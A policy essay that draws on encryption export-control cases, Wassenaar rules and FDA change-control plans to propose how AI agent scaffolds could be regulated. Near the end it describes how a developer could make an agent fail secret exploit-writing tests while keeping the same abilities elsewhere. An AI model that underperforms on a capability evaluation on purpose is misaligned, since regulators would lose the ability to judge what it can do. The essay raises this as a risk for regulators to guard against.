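Printed books were exempt from the export controls. In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he could export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which contains source code for several encryption methods. The department told him in less than three weeks that he could. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same source code, and the department classified the disk as a munition.

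The U.S. State Department (1995) explained the difference in a letter rejecting his final appeal. It controlled the disk because the software "can function to encrypt communications", not because of any information in it. A user could easily turn the text files on the disk into a working program.

Typing or scanning code from a book took longer than copying a file, but people did it. In 1997 PGP's publisher printed the source code of a new version as a set of books and legally shipped them abroad. Volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program.

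A similar exemption would be even easier to use for many scaffolds. Some are a single file of code, and much of what makes a scaffold work can be a page or two of English instructions.

### Whether code is speech

Karn sued, arguing that the First Amendment protected his disk. In March 1996 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that it did, but upheld the control. The court accepted that the government objected to what the code could do, rather than to any idea in it. Such a rule is valid if it serves an important government interest and restricts speech no more than necessary. Karn replied that people abroad could already get the code from the book or the internet. The court refused to second-guess the President on foreign policy.

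Before an appeals court could rule, President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. In *Karn v. Department of State*, the D.C. Circuit then returned the case to the lower court for reconsideration under the new rules. The move made less difference than it might have because, according to Hecker, the Commerce Department's general exemption for publicly available software did not cover encryption software.

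As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department told him he needed a licence for the source code, for a paper describing the method, and for English instructions for programming it. After he sued, the department withdrew its claim over the paper.

In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the code was speech even though it could also control a computer. A system that requires a licence before publication is constitutional only with strong safeguards, and the encryption rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or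 foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide, but could avoid the deadline by referring the application to the President, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court.

Judge Nelson dissented because he thought that hardly anybody wanted encryption source code for its ideas, and that exporting it was mostly a way of giving people a tool. The majority emphasised that its ruling was narrow. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no opinion on object code.

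The Ninth Circuit soon withdrew the decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that panel ruled. MTSU's *Bernstein v. United States Department of States (District Court of California) (1997)* therefore treats the lower court's ruling for Bernstein as the leading case on encryption and the First Amendment.

The third plaintiff, Peter Junger, taught a law school course on computers and wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but an electronic copy could require a licence. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. A court must still consider what the code can do when it weighs the government's reasons for a restriction, and the government must show that the harm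 is real and that the restriction would reduce it. The Sixth Circuit sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

The Supreme Court never took up the question. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* concludes that rulings generally depended on whether a court saw the code as expressive or functional. No appeals court decided whether a licensing system with firm deadlines and a right to appeal would have been constitutional.

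Requiring a licence to publish scaffolds in the United States would raise this question again. A rule based on measured performance, with thresholds like the 20% and 10% suggested earlier, would leave officials less discretion than the encryption rules did. The measurements could also help the government prove that the harm was real, which the Sixth Circuit required it to do.

The English text in a scaffold would be harder to classify. The Ninth Circuit considered Bernstein's English instructions even closer to the core of protected speech than his source code. It also anticipated computers that respond to spoken commands, and wrote that such computers shouldn't give the government unlimited power over speech. But the judges relied partly on source code being unable to run a computer until somebody converts it to object code. An agent can act on a prompt as soon as it receives it, so the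 government would have a stronger argument that the text is a tool.

### The rules of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended most of the restrictions. American companies could export encryption products with any key length to private customers abroad after a technical review. They could generally go ahead if they heard nothing within 30 days of submitting a complete request. They could also export retail products to foreign governments. Seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, remained off limits.

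Public source code needed no review. A programmer only had to email the government a copy or the web address by the time of publication. Posting the code where anyone could download it didn't count as knowingly exporting it to one of the seven countries.

A regulator could adopt the same notification rule for scaffolds. Sending the email would take programmers a few minutes, and safety testers would learn about new public scaffolds without searching for them. But the rule would not stop anyone from using a dangerous scaffold, and people who built scaffolds for crime wouldn't send the email.

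The bureau let a company lengthen the keys in a product that had already passed review if the company sent a letter certifying that nothing else about the encryption had changed. Other patches and upgrades needed no new review if they didn't change the encryption capacity. Scaffold developers would find it much harder to certify that an update had no effect on capability, because a small change to an instruction can affect thousands of tasks.

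### Programs with a hole for encryption

Snuffle couldn't encrypt anything without a hash function, which turns an input into a number of fixed length, and Bernstein had left that part out. The export rules didn't control hash functions, and many were publicly available. Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to show that a few pages of code could turn a hash function into an encryption system, which in his view made the rules' distinction between the two absurd.

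A scaffold is similarly incomplete, because it does little until someone connects it to a model. If the model is permitted and the scaffold is unregulated, regulators who assess each separately can miss what they do together. The State Department avoided this problem with Snuffle by controlling the incomplete program as if it were complete.

Companies had a similar problem with software that contained no encryption but had an interface, or "hook", where a customer could add some. An email program might have a function that sends each message to an outside module before transmission. The American company could ship the program without a module, and a foreign customer could install one with 128-bit keys.

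*I need exportable crypto revisited* (1995), a post on a mailing list for privacy-minded programmers, quotes a message in which Perry Metzger warned that a product with hooks for arbitrary encryption would be nearly impossible to export. The person replying had heard the same but couldn't find a clear basis for it in the regulations. The munitions list did cover components "specifically designed or modified" for encryption systems. By 1999 the Commerce Department's rules covered software "specially designed or modified" for the use of encryption software. Hecker reads this as including a program that calls an outside encryption library through an interface made for that purpose, even if it contains no encryption code.

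Programmers quickly saw a way around this. In *Crippled Notes export encryption*, Salz (1996) responded to a question about how anyone could define a hook by suggesting a general interface for transforming data. The exported version could use it for compression, and a version sold only in the United States could also use it for encryption. An official could not have told from the interface which use the programmer intended.

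The January 2000 rules finally defined an "open cryptographic interface" as a mechanism designed to let customers add encryption without the manufacturer's help. Products with such an interface couldn't use the main exception to the licence requirement, unless the customer was a foreign subsidiary of an American company. According to Hecker's *Analysis of Proposed Changes to U.S. Encryption Export Regulations*, an interface could fall outside this definition by serving general purposes, supporting only a fixed kind of encryption, or accepting only modules that the manufacturer had digitally signed. The last two options don't work for a program distributed as source code, because users can edit out the restriction. The final rules solved this problem by exempting publicly available source code.

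The same three choices exist for AI. A hosted model's owner could restrict it to a fixed set of tools, or to scaffolds that the owner has approved and signed. Anyone who runs open weights could ignore either restriction. The interface between a model and its scaffold is as general as it can be, since it mostly carries text. A rule that excluded general interfaces would miss nearly every scaffold, and one that included them would cover nearly every product that uses a language model.

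### Intrusion software

Governments tried again to define dangerous software in December 2013. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, wanted to restrict the spyware that companies were selling to repressive governments. It defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's normal operation so that the program ran instructions from outside.

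The entry controlled products specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing such software. It did not control intrusion software itself, since that might have made anyone who crossed a border with an infected laptop an exporter.

But defenders also write programs that break through a computer's protections, to prove that a flaw is real. Commercial tools for penetration testing generate such programs automatically. A researcher who explained a flaw in detail to a software maker in another country might be exporting controlled technology. When the United States proposed its version of the rule in 2015, security companies and researchers objected so strongly that the government never put it into effect. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal complications.

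In December 2017, four years after adding the entry, the Wassenaar countries narrowed it. They replaced "operation" and "communication" with "command and control", which describes how an attacker directs spyware after installing it. They also exempted technology exchanged to report flaws or respond to attacks.

The revised entry still covers products specially designed to generate intrusion software. A private scaffold built for writing exploits could plausibly qualify, so exporting one may already require a licence. Claude Code probably doesn't qualify because it is made for general programming, even though the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign built its attack system around it. The "specially designed" condition excludes ordinary tools, including those that work just as well for an attacker. Wassenaar's software controls also generally exempt anything in the public domain, so publishing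 the exploit-writing scaffold would take it outside the entry.

### Failure or useful delay

Critics of the encryption controls argue that they failed. PGP had spread around the world by the early 1990s, and foreigners could buy books containing encryption source code. The trade-secret ciphers RC2 and RC4 both appeared on the internet. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the computer industry regarded the new rules as a victory after a long struggle.

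The National Research Council concluded that the controls were meant only "to delay the spread" of strong encryption, and that senior intelligence officials expected to lose access to more communications eventually. The controls also gave the government information, because companies had to explain their products to it before exporting them.

By that standard, the controls probably had some success. For most of the decade, the standard export versions of popular American software had weak encryption, and most people use whatever encryption a product comes with. Companies that wanted to sell one version everywhere also had a reason to weaken the encryption they sold at home. We can't tell how long the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, since many customers might not have wanted it before online shopping became common.

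The delay also did harm that continued after the rules ended. In 2015, researchers discovered the FREAK attack, which made some browsers and websites use the weak keys from the old export versions. Many websites still supported those keys fifteen years after the government stopped requiring them.

An intelligence agency benefits if most of its targets use weak encryption, even if some switch to PGP, but a red line against AI systems that can attack a power grid offers much less protection if even one group crosses it. The encryption controls were most effective against large companies with products to sell and least effective against determined individuals. Controls on scaffolds would probably have the same weakness, although slowing the spread of the best attack tools by a year could still give defenders time to fix flaws.

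Scaffolds are easier to control than encryption software in one respect. Somebody who got PGP on a floppy disk in 1995 could encrypt messages on a home computer with no further help, but a scaffold for writing exploits also needs a model that can do each step at least occasionally, and enough chips to run it. A government could try to withhold the model or the chips without stopping the scaffold itself. That option is largely gone for models whose weights are already public, if they are small enough to run on chips that nobody has to declare.

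## Pre-approved changes to AI medical devices

The encryption rules of January 2000 let a company patch a reviewed product freely as long as the encryption stayed the same. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a harder problem with AI medical devices, because updates are usually meant to change how well the device works. FDA must authorise most software that analyses scans or monitors for signs of danger before it can be sold. Manufacturers then want to retrain their software on the new data that hospitals keep producing. If a company updates its product every month and each review takes three months, about three applications will always be pending, and FDA will keep approving versions that are already out of date.

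### When a change needs a new application

Many medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. A device with no predicate can use the De Novo procedure if its risks are manageable. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires more evidence.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) summarises the older test for changes. A 510(k) device needs a new application if a change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in the intended use. A device with premarket approval needs one for any change that affects safety or effectiveness, with some exceptions. Manufacturers apply the test themselves and keep records of the smaller changes.

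The test covers improvements too. A retrained model that misses fewer tumours is significantly more effective, so the company may need permission to release it. The test also applies whether or not the change involved training. A new prompt that changes a device's advice to doctors could need a new application, but the draft treaty's training limits would not cover it.

### Approval in advance

In 2019 FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe future changes in their original application, so that reviewers could approve the device and the changes together. FDA calls this description a predetermined change control plan. The first plans date from 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), so FDA was accepting them before any law mentioned them.

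In December 2022, Congress added section 515C (U.S. Code § 360e–4) to the device law. Under this section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a company can't sell an unfinished product on the promise of later updates. FDA may set performance requirements and require the manufacturer to notify people if the device doesn't work as intended.

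Section 515C also bars competitors from using the updated version of a device as a predicate until FDA has cleared that version in a later application. Until then, they can use only the version from before the changes. Without this limit, a competitor could match the updated version and then update its own product under another plan, and a third company could use that product as its predicate. After a few rounds, the newest device might have little in common with anything FDA had examined.

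The FDA published nonbinding guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Both versions recommend a plan with three parts, which the 2024 text explains in detail.

The first part describes the changes. FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining to reduce errors or accepting images from another camera. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The changes must stay within the device's intended use.

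The second part is a protocol for making and testing the changes. It covers how the company will collect data, retrain the model, measure performance and deliver the update. The company has to keep its test data away from the people developing the model and set the passing score in advance. If a new version fails and the company can't trace the failure to something outside the plan, it records the result and doesn't release the change.

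In the last part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and how the changes might affect one another. Two updates that are harmless on their own could cause trouble together, for example if one makes an alarm more sensitive and the other makes it louder.

Departing from the plan generally makes the device illegal to sell, and FDA can seek a court order or seize the device. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new application.

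FDA had authorised over 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. That total doesn't show how many of the devices have plans for pre-approved changes. Other countries may adopt such plans, since an international forum of device regulators has finalised principles for them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

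### An alarm that learns to predict

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive care software that analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to raise fewer false alarms without missing many more real emergencies.

FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most 3 percentage points. The company retrains the model and tests it as promised. False alarms fall significantly, and the test results rule out a detection rate below 87%. The company updates the label, tells its users and releases the new version without applying to FDA.

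In the second scenario, retraining leaves both error rates unchanged, but the company notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to advertise this. The company has to apply for approval because the plan has no method for testing predictions, and a doctor may treat a prediction differently from an alarm about current instability.

The company in this example noticed the new ability and wanted to sell it. A company that tested only for false alarms and missed emergencies might never have found it. Similarly, a scaffold update meant to improve debugging might also improve exploit writing, and tests of debugging alone wouldn't reveal that.

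A change can also fall outside a plan because of how the company tests it. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as its plan allows, but has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan. The manufacturer therefore needs a new application.

### A real update

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, an authorised device that analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Some of the researchers work for the device's manufacturer.

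The original version used only the scan. The update added a second type of neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. When those details are missing, the device uses the original model. This is a large technical change, but the plan covered it and the device still has the same medical purpose.

The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Of the 83 who had the disease, the new version identified 37 and the old one 34. Among the other 217, the new version was right about 191 and the old one about 188. Differences this small could easily be chance, but the plan required only that the new version be no more than 10 percentage points worse on either measure, and the result was comfortably within that margin.

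A margin like this could let a device deteriorate gradually. If each of five updates lowered the detection rate by 3 points, each could pass when compared only with the previous version, but the device would lose 15 points in total. FDA therefore recommends also comparing every new version with the original, which would stop the decline by the fourth update. Fibresolve's plan also held the new version to the minimum scores set for the original.

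### Devices built on language models

A plan works best when a device gives one kind of answer and changes only when its manufacturer releases a new version. Devices built on language models often do neither. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that FDA's list of parts that can change now includes prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails, all of which belong to a scaffold.

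FDA raised the subject in a discussion paper in August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Covington thinks formal policy could take months or years.

The FDA discussion paper's proposals fit scaffolds better than most AI laws do. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers, explains that FDA would test the finished product as people will use it, not the language model alone. One of the ten proposed groups of tests is specifically for agents and would check whether the agent plans within safe limits, recognises tool errors and stops for a person before doing anything irreversible.

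FDA also considers what happens when another company supplies the model. If that company updates a hosted model, the device may change without its manufacturer doing anything. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate a fixed model version and advance notice of changes.

One of the larger questions in the paper is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, partly because studies before launch can bankrupt small companies. Lenz (2026) is more doubtful. She writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that FDA has been reluctant to make this trade in the past and hasn't explained how a manufacturer should set a passing score for a device with such varied output.

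The trade is much less attractive for a red line. A hospital can stop using a device that gives bad advice, and the manufacturer can restore an older version. But if monitoring reveals that a downloadable agent can attack power grids, the developer can't take back the copies people already have.

### The European rule

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act deals with planned changes much more briefly. A high-risk system must undergo a new compliance assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after they go on sale, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider specified it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

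Scaffold updates that involve no learning may get similar treatment, because the Act's general definition of a substantial modification excludes changes the provider planned for in the first assessment. The provider has to document how the system will keep complying, but the Act doesn't prescribe a detailed protocol like the FDA's.

The two systems also differ in who approves the plan. FDA reviews every plan itself, but for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, the provider does its own assessment, so no outsider has to agree that the planned changes are safe. Article 43(4) probably wouldn't apply to the five programmers' hacking agent, since the agent could stay out of the high-risk category.

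### A plan for a scaffold

Suppose a regulator has reviewed the five programmers' agent and found that it completes 12% of an official set of exploit-writing tasks. The red line is 20%, so the regulator allows the company to sell it. The company wants to keep improving the scaffold without a new review each time, and proposes this plan:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Stated use | finding and repairing flaws in software that the customer has a right to test |
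| Model | DeepSeek-R1 with its weights unchanged |
| Permitted changes | rewording instructions, improving summaries of long sessions, adding retries, fixing tool errors |
| Permitted tools | code search, file editing, a debugger and a shell, on a sealed machine with no internet access |
| Tests before each release | at most 30 successes on 200 secret exploit-writing tasks, and no violations on 100 tasks that tempt the agent to break its limits |
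| Limits on autonomy | 50 million tokens per task, four copies at once, and a person's approval before any change to live software |
| Events that force a new review | any training, a new model, a new tool, internet access, higher limits, a failed test, a serious incident or a new stated use |

The company would add an impact assessment explaining how each permitted change might raise the exploit score, alone or combined with the others.

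The limit of 30 successes allows for chance variation. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would stay within it only about 5% of the time. An agent whose true rate is still 12% would exceed it by chance about 8% of the time, leading to an unnecessary review.

Some updates are easy to classify. If the company adds an instruction to recreate a missing file after a tool error, as one of the *Self-Harness* models did, it runs the tests and releases the update. If the company lets the agent look up documentation online, the update needs a new review, because an attack could come through the same connection. Fine-tuning the model on the company's logs also requires one, even when the training run is far too small to be reportable under the draft treaty. The plan covers both training and scaffolding, which closes the regulatory gap between them for this one product.

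The list of tools restricts an agent less than it appears to, since an agent with a shell can write and run its own programs, including tools not on the list. The sealed machine is the restriction that matters, because it limits what those programs can reach.

The agent's memory causes another difficulty, because notes saved after each session can change its behaviour without a new release. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes, and changes that differ between hospitals, if the manufacturer sets boundaries for them. The company could similarly delete the notes after each project and run the tests with a full set of notes loaded. Scaffolds that rewrite themselves would need a stricter boundary, such as running every new version in isolation until it passes the tests.

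The cost is manageable if the company groups its changes. At AISI's average of about $10 for a long hacking run, the exploit tests cost $2,000 per release. Three releases a week would cost about $312,000 a year, and one a month would cost $24,000. The second set of tests would add to this cost and give limited assurance. An agent that commits no violations in 100 tasks could still commit them on up to about 3% of similar tasks, which would be as many as 30 violations a month if it handles 1,000 jobs.

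The exploit test also reverses a manufacturer's usual incentive to score well, because this plan sets a maximum score, while medical plans mostly set minimums. The company therefore benefits if the testers run the agent badly. Outside testers would have to run the test, keep the tasks secret and report only whether the agent passed. If they gave detailed scores, the company could learn to make the agent fail tasks that resembled the test while it kept the same abilities elsewhere.

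### Strangers and general-purpose agents

The sample plan depends on a narrow stated use. A general-purpose agent may write a company's website and also examine its network, and its developer can truthfully describe both as programming. FDA has begun to face this problem in medicine. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks in the discussion paper. One solution is to make the device narrower. Innolitics mentions a product from UpDoc that FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model handles the conversation, but a fixed protocol inside the product controls the treatment. A general-purpose agent with such tight limits would lose most of its value.

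A regulator could instead keep a list of dangerous abilities and test every agent for them, whatever its stated use. That would work for exploit writing, which a computer can score. Fibresolve's test was also reliable, because surgeons had taken tissue from 94.7% of the patients and the researchers could compare the device's answers with a well-supported diagnosis. An agent's ability to manipulate voters or speed up AI research is much harder to score. Running 200 attempts at a project the size of Carlini's compiler before each update would also be impractical.

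Device law also depends on FDA being able to find the manufacturer. The manufacturer writes the plan, keeps the records, runs the tests and loses its right to sell if it breaks the rules. An open-source scaffold may have hundreds of contributors in different countries, some anonymous. If one person adds a browser, another removes the token limit, and a customer combines the two changes on a private machine, each could say that somebody else should have run the tests.

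When a scaffold uses a hosted model, the host could take over some of the manufacturer's role. It could compare the tool descriptions, model and token use in its records with a registered plan, and refuse any request that includes a tool the plan doesn't list. A dishonest developer could still describe a web browser as a file search, and a scaffold built around downloaded weights would have no host to check it.
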